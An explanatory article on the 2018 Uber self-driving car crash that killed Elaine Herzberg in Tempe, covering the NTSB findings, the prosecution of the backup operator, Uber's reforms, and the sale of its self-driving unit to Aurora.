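# After the Uber self-driving crash in Tempe: the prosecutions, the halt to testing and the sale to Aurora

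## What happened in Tempe, and what did federal investigators conclude?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Hers is the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the unit developing its self-driving cars, had fitted it with an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes without human input while switched on. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat. She had worked for ATG since June 2017 as an operator, also called a safety driver or backup driver, who watches the road and takes over when the system fails.

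ATG kept 40 such cars in Tempe and employed 254 operators there to ride in them along mapped routes and gather data for improving the system. Vasquez was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile loop. She had already completed it 73 times with the ADS driving, and ATG's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Most public knowledge of what followed comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes.

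### The last 5.6 seconds

The road was dry, the streetlights were on, and the car was travelling at 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and had walked about 10 feet out from the central median. The ADS tracked her from then until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
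|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
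| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; ADS plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; ADS registers an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds, ADS plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The changing labels mattered because the ADS predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a likely goal based on its label. For example, it would normally expect a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. When an object's label changed, the ADS discarded the earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object and assumed she was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It did not predict that she would cross the road, despite having several seconds of data showing her crossing.

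The car's software could detect people outside crosswalks, but it did not assign them the goal of crossing. It might still have worked out a crossing path from a person's measured speed if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one. Fortune's (2019) report that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers" is therefore slightly too strong.

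At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's lane and the plan to steer around her no longer worked. ATG's design defined an emergency as one requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the ADS suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. ATG told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If braking at the permitted maximum could still prevent a collision after that second, the ADS would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even if braking hard would make the crash less severe.

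The system did not alert Vasquez when the suppression began, so her first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down about six seconds before the collision and looked up again about one second before it. The car had slowed from 44 mph to 39 mph when it hit Herzberg, mostly because its planned route turned right at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

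The ADS reported no sensor or system fault on the trip and behaved as ATG had designed it. ATG itself supplied the record of the system's classifications, and the technical group behind the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual document, included one representative each from Uber and Volvo. But investigators compared the data on the car's motion with data from Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed.

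### Was there room to stop?

The Volvo was traveling at 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second. Tempe police calculated that on that stretch of road it could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared. Stopping distance under steady braking is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needed about 70 feet to stop. A driver 350 feet away would have had 280 feet, or 4.3 seconds, to notice Herzberg and press the brake and still stop in time. Even at the automated driving system's limit of 0.71 g, the car would have needed only about 90 feet to stop.

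The NTSB accepts that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at 350 feet. The car was still finishing a bend and had not yet emerged from under a highway overpass, and drivers in a bend seldom look far outside their own lane. The agency's firmer starting point is 243 feet, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car had reached the straight and Herzberg was stepping into the through lane on its left. The same calculation leaves about 2.7 seconds to react from there, but the agency allows only 1.9, or 3.5 from first detection. Its figures roughly equal the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop. This method is cautious because a braking car takes longer to reach any given spot. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would "likely" have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

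Poor visibility does not seem to have been the problem. Investigators at the scene judged the street lighting sufficient. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague of similar height and clothing to Herzberg, and saw her from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and was presumably looking for her, so the test is weak evidence of what an ordinary driver would have seen at 44 mph.

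By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within the ADS's braking limit. About 75 feet remained, and stopping from 43 mph at the permitted maximum of 0.71 g takes 87 feet. Even if the brakes had reached that maximum instantly, the car would have struck Herzberg at roughly 15 to 18 mph. The ADS also limited how quickly braking could build, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, which puts the likely impact speed in the low to mid thirties. A full 0.92 g stop takes about 68 feet, which would have been just short enough, but only with no reaction time. In practice, braking at that stage could only reduce the impact speed, and ATG's design lost most of that benefit by waiting for one of the remaining 1.2 seconds.

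### Probable cause and contributing factors

On 19 November 2019 the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that a television programme was streaming to her account for the whole drive, but which phone she was looking at was later disputed.

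The agency also listed contributing factors, three of which concerned ATG: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people supervising a usually reliable machine to stop watching it closely. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Safety culture means the shared habits, rules and checks an organisation uses to manage risk.

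Herzberg's crossing was another factor. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, signs on the median prohibited crossing, and her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment. Investigators concluded only that the drug had "possibly" impaired her judgement. The median also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, which the city later replaced with rocks.

The last factor was weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department. As long as a person sat in the test car, Arizona required no application or safety plan, only compliance with ordinary traffic rules. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, investigators learned that state bodies had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

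The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized something different from the formal finding. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him calling the failures of both the automated driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". In Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019), he describes the collision as "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

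### Automation complacency and ATG's decisions

Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people are worse at catching failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable system tends to make its supervisor more complacent. The same pattern has appeared in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The NTSB had also cited overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida and California. The problem was known by 2018, so Uber had good reason to expect trouble with a safety plan that relied on a person watching a mostly reliable system.

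ATG had begun with two people in each car. One sat ready to take over, while the other sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, ATG merged the jobs. A new tablet had made the logging easier, and using one operator per car allowed ATG to put more cars on the road. The change removed a second person who could watch the road and whose presence might have discouraged the operator from watching television. The remaining operator's job also now included looking away from the road at the tablet, which was mounted in the centre of the dashboard. Vasquez had started training as the second person and switched to working alone that October.

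The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. ATG disabled both whenever the ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. These problems were real, but the companies' engineers showed after the crash that they could be solved.

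Volvo later simulated the collision with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. These results deserve some caution because Volvo made the car, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, at the speed of the Tempe crash, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it.

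With the second operator gone and Volvo's braking disabled, the remaining safeguard was the operator's attention, which ATG rarely checked. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors said they rarely watched the footage, usually only after someone had reported a problem. ATG could not document how often they watched it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phone use. ATG dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its disciplinary scheme called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle. Finding 18 cases with so few checks suggests that phone use was more common than the company knew. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

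ATG had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no background in safety. The gap shows most clearly in how the company handled people crossing outside crosswalks. Its software did not provide for them, even though operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians and ATG's training course used motorised dummies to prepare staff for them.

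Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, focused on complacency in a statement he attached to the report. He wrote that the crash was no accident, because everything about it was predictable "except for the exact time and place". He attributed Vasquez's behaviour to complacency after 73 uneventful trips round the loop. He also saw complacency in her managers, who had dropped the second operator because the tests were going well and had installed cameras that nobody monitored.

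Visual Expert, a website on human perception, calls the decision to name Vasquez's complacency as the probable cause "highly surprising" for an agency that accepts the evidence on how badly people monitor automation. The criticism has some force, because the report describes her distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", and an employer can be expected to plan for the typical effects of the work it assigns. But most of the research concerns attention that fades, and streaming a programme for an entire shift on the road goes further than that. The report also calls one long look down, earlier in the trip, "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", and does not fully reconcile the two descriptions.

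### Why probable cause is not legal fault

The agency's ranking of the causes has less legal weight than it may appear to. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties, and they do not determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". No court tests the evidence against a standard of proof. The agency names a probable cause to recommend ways of preventing future crashes. In American criminal procedure, the same phrase has an unrelated meaning, the grounds police need for a search or an arrest.

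The U.S. Code also prohibits the use of any part of a Board report in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. Investigators' factual reports remain admissible under the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, so a court could hear the second-by-second record of what the ADS did without hearing the agency's opinion of why Herzberg died. The statute does not mention criminal trials.

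## Why was the operator prosecuted and not Uber?

Different prosecutors made the decisions on Uber and the operator. Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose county attorney, Bill Montgomery, stepped aside because his office had worked with Uber, on a public safety campaign according to the law firm Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*. Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, agreed only to decide on charges. She cleared Uber in March 2019 and sent the file back to Maricopa, whose prosecutors charged Vasquez 17 months later.

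### The Yavapai letter

Polk (2019) wrote in a short letter to Montgomery dated 4 March that her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She did not say which offences she had considered, or whether the case against Uber failed on its conduct, its state of mind or the cause of the death, and her office offered no further explanation.

Polk did explain in the letter why the case could return to Maricopa. Montgomery's conflict of interest concerned Uber, so she reasoned that clearing Uber removed it. But Vasquez's obvious defence was to blame Uber, and the office that now had to weigh that defence had once partnered with the company on a campaign. Nothing in the public record shows that the campaign influenced the charge, and Montgomery had left for the state Supreme Court by the time his successor, Allister Adel, announced it.

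Polk also wanted more evidence about the operator. She thought the dashcam video probably misrepresented the collision, and she asked for an expert to determine what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" and when. The footage makes the street look very dark. Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, had watched it soon after the crash and said any driver would have struggled to avoid Herzberg. Her own investigators later called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to *Prosecutor* in the local newspaper Phoenix New Times.

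Polk declined to charge Uber eight months before the NTSB published its criticisms of ATG. Prosecutors could have looked at Uber again, because declining to charge is not an acquittal, but they never charged the company. Reopening its case would presumably have revived Maricopa County's conflict of interest.

### What a case against Uber would have needed

Arizona law lets prosecutors charge a company with a crime on three grounds, set out in Arizona State Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*. One is failing to carry out a specific legal duty, which would have been hard to use because Arizona placed so few duties on companies testing self-driving cars. Another is a crime that any employee commits on the company's behalf, but this mostly applies to minor offences, and negligent homicide is a felony. The most likely ground was the conduct of senior staff, which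 makes a company guilty if its directors or a "high managerial agent" engaged in the criminal conduct, authorised it or "recklessly tolerated" it.

An Arizona jury had already convicted a company of negligent homicide and endangerment (Quimbee, *State v. Far West Water & Sewer Inc*). The company appealed, arguing that its president and the supervisor of its sewage division were not high managerial agents. In 2010 the Court of Appeals ruled that both were, because they had discretion over important operational and safety matters (PastPaperHero, *State v. Far W. Water & Sewer, Inc*). ATG's head of operations, who was also its safety manager, would probably have met that test.

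Prosecutors would then have had to prove criminal negligence. AZ Bike Law's *Driver in fatal Uber crash rejects plea deal* quotes the definition, under which a person "fails to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and the failure is a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in that situation. Prosecutors would also have had to prove that Herzberg would have lived if not for the company's conduct.

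The best-known evidence of what Uber's managers knew is an email that Robbie Miller, an operations manager in its self-driving truck division, sent to executives and company lawyers on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. According to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), he complained that some of the car division's operators seemed poorly trained and that they had damaged cars on almost half the days in February. He wanted two people in every car again, and said a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely. The news site The Information published the email in December 2018, before Polk wrote her letter.

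A second Uber employee, a technical program manager, called a Tempe detective after the crash and spoke for 48 minutes. Vasquez's lawyers later described the recording in a court filing. By their account, the manager said he had warned his superiors about inattentive operators two years earlier and proposed remedies, which Uber rejected. He also said that other operators had fallen asleep in the cars and that Uber had moved to one operator per car without an approved safety assessment. The lawyers say he offered documents to support this, but the detective never asked for them.

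The evidence on causation was fairly strong, because Volvo's simulations suggested that the braking system ATG had disabled would probably have prevented the collision. State of mind was harder to prove, since executives had only five days to act on Miller's email. The program manager's warnings, if the documents bore them out, would have been more damaging, because they suggest that managers knew of the risk and accepted it. That would be recklessness, which is more serious than negligence and also meets Arizona's test for negligence. But Uber could have answered that it banned phone use, trained its operators and dismissed some who broke the rule. The evidence called for a fuller explanation than Polk gave, though it is far from clear that a jury would have convicted.

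If Uber had been convicted, it would have been fined, since a company cannot go to prison. Arizona State Legislature's *13-803. Fines against enterprises* lists factors a court considers when it departs from the standard fine, such as the company's income, the harm done and whether the offence made money.

A civil trial might also have made more of Uber's records public, but Uber settled privately with Herzberg's relatives on 28 March 2018, ten days after her death. Vasquez's lawyers argued that the company paid quickly to avoid disclosing its documents. That is plausible but unproven, because companies also settle early to limit bad publicity. The settlement did not prevent a prosecution. Relatives later filed notices of claim against Tempe and the state, seeking $10 million from each.

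### The evidence against Vasquez

On 27 August 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. A grand jury is a panel of citizens who decide whether the prosecutor's evidence justifies a charge, normally without hearing from the defence. She pleaded not guilty on 15 September. Phoenix New Times' *Uber Backup Driver Indicted in 2018 Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman* quotes a statement in which Adel said that anyone who "gets behind the wheel of a car" has a responsibility to control it safely. Adel was comparing Vasquez to an ordinary driver, a comparison Vasquez's lawyers soon contested.

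During the drive, Vasquez's personal phone was streaming *The Voice*, a singing contest, on Hulu. A Tempe detective told the grand jury that the cabin video showed her looking down at least 166 times towards her right knee, where he believed the phone was, and sometimes smiling or laughing. The NTSB had estimated that she spent 34% of the trip looking at the phone.

The detective also testified that an attentive driver would easily have avoided the crash. He assumed that such a driver would have noticed Herzberg from 143 feet away. At 43.5 mph, the speed he used, the car travelled 64 feet per second and needed about 69 feet to brake to a stop. A driver who reacted in half a second would have stopped within about 100 feet.

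That reaction time was a weak point. The detective's conclusion rested on 0.5 seconds, a figure he had taken from Vasquez's eye movements in the video, but he told jurors he had used the slowest value in the published range, which his report gave as 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. At 1.25 seconds, the stopping distance rises to about 148 feet. His report included this second calculation, which had the car hitting Herzberg at 12 mph, but he did not mention it to the jurors.

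Even so, the correction does little to show that the crash was unavoidable. Braking would have delayed the car by about half a second, and in that time Herzberg would have walked another two or three feet at the pace the detective estimated. He had testified that she needed only another foot and a half to clear the car. The operator's lawyers also relied on the NTSB's view that a driver would have noticed Herzberg from 243 feet, but that is a longer distance than the detective allowed. A driver who took 1.25 seconds to react at that distance would have stopped about 95 feet short of her.

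### Which phone was she looking at?

In 2021 Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to a grand jury. *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* argued that the detective had confused her two phones, a personal one in a gold case and a work one in a black case. The police examination found the Hulu app only on the gold phone. The lawyers said the cabin video showed her placing the black phone by her knee at the start of the shift and, after the crash, picking up the gold one from what appeared to be the passenger seat.

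The operator's lawyers said she was only listening to *The Voice*, which Uber allowed, and was looking down at Slack, which headquarters used to message operators. They said Uber required operators to follow these messages during a shift and reprimanded those who did not reply promptly. They also said Uber let operators look away from the road for up to five seconds at a time.

The evidence about the phones is specific and seriously weakens the claim that Vasquez was watching television, but it does not show that she was reading Slack. Her lawyers said they believed that the software police used in 2018 could not detect Slack messages, so the phone examination could not confirm what was on the screen. On the night of the crash, Vasquez gave police a different explanation. She said she had been monitoring the self-driving interface, the tablet in the centre of the dashboard, and denied looking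 at her phone. Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* reports that Uber said in 2018 it did not train operators to look at the diagnostics while the car was moving.

On either account Vasquez's eyes were off the road, and her lawyers accepted that she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Which phone she was looking at therefore doesn't affect whether an attentive operator could have saved Herzberg, but it does affect how badly Vasquez departed from reasonable care, which is central to negligent homicide. Watching a show would have broken Uber's rules for her own entertainment, whereas reading work messages would have been part of her job. Five seconds of reading at 44 mph would still be hard to excuse, but much of the blame would fall on whoever designed a job that required her to watch both the road and a phone.

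### An ordinary driver or an operator?

The motion's other main argument was that the grand jury had judged Vasquez by the wrong standard. The legal test is what a reasonable person would do "in the situation", which her lawyers said meant someone supervising an automated car. The phrase "automation complacency" does not appear in the grand jury transcript. Her lawyers also said the grand jurors never heard that ATG had removed the second operator, that Volvo's tests suggested its own system would have prevented the crash, or that an Uber employee had warned police not to trust the company.

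Kratter and Morrison went further and argued that if distraction is a typical result of supervising automation, it cannot by definition be a gross departure from reasonable care. This does not follow, because a court can find that a reasonable person would not speed even though many drivers do. Comparing Vasquez with other operators might even have hurt her, because an operator's main duty is to watch for the system's mistakes. As evidence that the detective had ignored automation, their motion quotes him saying that he was concerned with "what we expect of most people", but they concede in a footnote that he was talking about Volvo's technology.

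Still, jurors needed to understand Vasquez's situation to decide what was reasonable in it. Another operator, Adam Caplinger, took a photo with his phone on his first day alone in a car in Pittsburgh and reported himself. According to Wired, managers then showed him video of himself typing on the phone while the car was driving, which he did not remember doing. Uber fired him. His case suggests that even a conscientious operator could start using a phone without noticing, though it does not excuse Vasquez.

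### The State's reply and the ruling

Arizona prosecutors must show a grand jury any "clearly exculpatory" evidence, meaning evidence strong enough to deter it from bringing the charge, but they need not present the whole defence case. The prosecutors relied on this distinction in their reply, calling the two-phone argument an "alternative account of the events" that Vasquez was free to present at trial. Her lawyers complained that this left the argument unanswered. In the parts of the reply they quote, the prosecutors do not dispute where each phone was.

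A judge denied the motion and let the indictment stand, leaving the question of which phone she had been looking at for a trial jury.

The lawyers tried again on 13 June 2022, after the county attorney's office moved to fire a prosecutor over excessive charging in other cases. *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022) asked Rachel Mitchell, by then the county attorney, to hold Vasquez's prosecutors to the same standards and drop the case. Her office told ABC15 (*Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*) that the judge had already ruled on these issues and that trials belonged in a courtroom. The case continued but never reached trial.

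### The plea

Vasquez turned down an offer to plead guilty to negligent homicide as a "non-dangerous" felony, which would almost certainly have meant probation. If a jury had convicted her of the "dangerous" form, she would have faced four to eight years in prison. On 28 July 2023 she accepted a different deal and pleaded guilty to endangerment.

| | Negligent homicide (the charge) | Endangerment (the conviction) |
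|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Negligence: failing to perceive a serious risk that a reasonable person would have perceived | Recklessness: knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it |
| Harm | The defendant caused a death | The defendant exposed someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury |
| Level | Class 4 felony | Class 6 felony, the lowest class, if the risk was of death; otherwise a misdemeanour |
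| Penalty | Four to eight years in prison if "dangerous" | Up to two years in prison for a first felony; Vasquez received probation |

Endangerment requires a more blameworthy state of mind than negligent homicide, because the person must have been aware of the risk, but it carries a lighter penalty because prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone died. Vasquez therefore admitted to recklessness, but her conviction does not establish that she caused Herzberg's death. The plea deal also spared both sides a trial over the phones, the visibility and Uber's share of the blame. Lawyers often choose the offence in a plea bargain for its penalty, so her plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking that night.

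At the hearing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Morrison asked for six months of unsupervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* quotes him saying that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash "was not a question of if but when".

Judge David Garbarino sentenced the operator to three years of supervised probation, starting the same day. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to pay victims restitution for any economic loss and to get permission before leaving the state. It records the offence as "undesignated", which means the court could later designate it a felony or a misdemeanour. Until then, the law treats it as a misdemeanour for most purposes but as a felony for some, including gun ownership and sentencing for any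 later crime.

A full three-year term would have ended in late July 2026. The court must set the final label in a separate order, and it is unclear whether it has done so.

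## What became of Uber's self-driving programme?

ATG stopped testing on public roads at every site on 19 March 2018, the day after the crash, and called the halt a precaution while it reviewed its procedures. On 26 March Arizona's governor ordered the state transportation department to suspend ATG's permission to test there. ATG's cars had already stopped driving themselves in Arizona, so the order mainly meant that Uber could no longer decide for itself when to resume. Uber also let its California testing permit lapse at the end of March. In May it shut the Tempe operation and laid off Vasquez, whom it had suspended after the crash.

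ATG resumed testing on 20 December 2018, after an internal assessment and a voluntary outside review. It drove only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, and the NTSB reported that it was still driving only there in late 2019. Its top speed on the loop was 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in tests before the crash. At the ADS's old braking limit, a car needs about 30 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 95 feet from 45 mph. A clean record on the loop would have been weak evidence that the cars were ready for a road like Mill Avenue.

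### What ATG changed

| Failure before the crash | Change by December 2018 |
|---|---|
| One operator both watched the road and logged events | Two people ride in each car: one watches the road, the other logs events and acts as a second lookout |
| Supervisors rarely checked the cabin video | A camera system sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor |
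| ATG switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while the ADS drove | Both stay on |
| The ADS held back emergency braking for a second, and did not brake hard if a collision was unavoidable | The ADS brakes hard at once, even if it can only soften the impact |
| The ADS did not expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed | The ADS treats crossing as a possible goal and keeps the earlier positions |
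| The head of operations doubled as safety manager | A separate safety department, under a newly hired specialist, is independent of the development and testing teams |

These changes needed no technical breakthrough. ATG went back to the two-person crews it had used earlier. To keep Volvo's system on, ATG's engineers moved their own radar to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system takes priority when both command emergency braking.

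The braking change alone could have made the Tempe crash less severe. ATG ended the one-second delay and let braking force build faster, so the ADS could reach 0.71 g in about 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. If the car had braked that way from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 22 mph instead of 39. ATG had feared more false alarms, but told investigators that they had not increased since the change. It had tested this only at 25 mph. A faster car has to react to hazards when they are further away and harder to identify, so false alarms could be more common at 45 mph.

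The chime might have made Vasquez look up in time if it had sounded early enough in the last six seconds. The reports to supervisors would probably have mattered more, because she had looked down repeatedly throughout the drive. ATG said it used the system for coaching.

ATG also changed the operators' working conditions. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. The old rules had allowed ten hours of driving. Operators had to acknowledge the phone policy as a separate document for the first time. Any employee could report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop, which gave employees a formal way to raise warnings like the one in Robbie Miller's email.

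On 2 November 2018 ATG published a safety self-assessment and sent it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says such reports have "a very limited benefit", because companies submit them voluntarily and NHTSA does not evaluate them.

### ATG's simulation of the crash

ATG tested its new software in a simulation of the crash, using the road conditions and Herzberg's recorded positions. A September 2018 version recognised her as a pedestrian from about 290 feet away, 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path, began braking more than four seconds before that time and avoided her.

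The braking part of this result is easy to believe. Four seconds before impact the car was about 258 feet away, and stopping from 44 mph within that distance takes only about 0.25 g, roughly a third of what the old ADS allowed. It is less certain that the software would have recognised Herzberg that early on a real road, because ATG ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied closely and changed the software to handle. The result is good evidence that they fixed the faults that killed her, but it is weak evidence about any faults they had not yet found.

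### The terms of the sale to Aurora

On 7 December 2020 Uber announced that it was selling ATG to Aurora Innovation, a self-driving company founded in 2017. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, had led Google's self-driving team, and another of its founders, Drew Bagnell, had worked at ATG. Aurora had about 600 employees, compared with ATG's 1,200.

Uber paid cash in the sale rather than receiving it. Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the US securities regulator, states that Uber would transfer ATG to Aurora, invest $400 million in Aurora and end up with about 26% of the company. Uber, ATG's other investors and the staff who moved to Aurora would together hold about 40%. Urmson said Aurora would be worth $10 billion after the deal, according to Transport Topics (2020).

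At that valuation, Uber's 26% was worth $2.6 billion. Uber bought $400 million of those shares with cash and received the rest, about $2.2 billion, for its part of ATG. The combined 40% was worth $4 billion, which matches the price SiliconANGLE (2020) reported for ATG. But that 40% includes the shares Uber bought with cash, so ATG itself was worth closer to $3.6 billion.

This was about half of ATG's value in 2019, when Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund together invested $1 billion at a valuation of $7.25 billion (Debevoise & Plimpton, *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group*, 2020). The lower figure may still be too high, because it depends on Aurora being worth $6 billion. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) cites an estimate of just over $3 billion for Aurora a year earlier.

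Uber also got two seats on Aurora's board, one of them for its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and a promise that Aurora's self-driving cars would launch on Uber's network. Aurora could still work with other ride-hailing companies. Uber's most immediate benefit was probably no longer having to pay for ATG.

### Why Uber sold

Cost is the best-supported explanation for the sale. Chapman and Hull report that ATG was spending roughly $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021. SoftBank, the venture capital firm Benchmark and other investors had privately urged Khosrowshahi for months to rethink the programme. Uber had promised to turn a profit in 2021 and was already cutting other expensive projects. The pandemic, which their article does not mention, sharply reduced demand for rides in 2020 and must have made a project with no income harder to defend.

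Companies across the industry were finding that self-driving cars would take much more time and money than they had expected, so Uber could not tell its investors when the spending would pay off. A lawsuit by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had also damaged ATG, Uber's self-driving unit. Aurora planned to start with trucks on long-distance routes, which avoid much of the complexity of city streets.

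The crash was probably not the immediate reason for the sale. Toyota, Denso and SoftBank invested a year after Herzberg's death, when ATG was testing only on its short loop. They would hardly have valued the programme at $7.25 billion if the crash had ended confidence in it. But the crash did stop ATG's road testing for nine months, and for at least another eleven months ATG tested only at low speed on a single mile of road. Waymo, meanwhile, had logged millions of miles in more than two dozen cities. The crash therefore delayed ATG's eventual product, which made the programme's cost harder to justify.

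### The unfinished safety recommendation

ATG had not finished one of its reforms, a safety management system, when Uber sold the unit. Such a system is an organisation-wide method of finding and controlling risks, and is common in aviation. The NTSB had recommended in 2019 that ATG complete it, covering safety policy, risk management, regular checks that the controls work, and training and communication. ATG had told investigators in May 2019 that full implementation would take four to five years, which meant finishing in 2023 or 2024.

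An ATG manager named SanGiovanni later said the company had implemented such a system, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. Given that timetable, the system he described was probably still being built. When it announced the deal, Aurora (2020) praised ATG for having "built a strong safety culture", about a year after federal investigators had called that culture inadequate. ATG had made real changes by then, but Aurora, as the buyer, was not a neutral judge of them.

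The NTSB closed the recommendation on 26 April 2024, more than three years after Aurora took over ATG, but its public list does not include the reason. The agency closes recommendations when the recipient complies, but also when the recipient refuses or the advice no longer applies, so the closure does not prove that anyone finished the system.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora began commercial driverless trucking between Dallas and Houston, Texas, in spring 2025. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reports that about six months later, when the company added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, its trucks had covered more than 100,000 driverless miles. By February 2026 it had ten driverless routes and expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, according to Phoenix Chamber's *Aurora triples driverless network to 10 routes*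 (2026).

Aurora had also planned to launch its second-generation hardware in the second quarter, on trucks without an observer on board, but the launch came in July. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Roush, the company fitting the equipment, aimed to produce trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

By October 2026 Aurora's trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles without a driver. Nordqvist (2026), in *Driverless trucks move beyond trials*, adds that trucks serving some customers were each running at a rate of more than 225,000 miles a year, which Aurora said was over twice as much as an ordinary truck. Two trucks at that rate would cover almost 500,000 miles in a year, so the operation has so far been small. The distance is also too short to establish how often the trucks will kill someone. ATG's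 cars had driven about 560,000 miles on the Tempe loop alone before the crash, though with operators on board.

Aurora is also spending faster than ATG did. In the second quarter of 2026 it had $2 million in revenue, lost $270 million and used $225 million of cash in operations, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. At that rate it would use about $900 million of cash a year, and the nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June would last a little over five quarters.

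### Uber's stake and its return to self-driving rides

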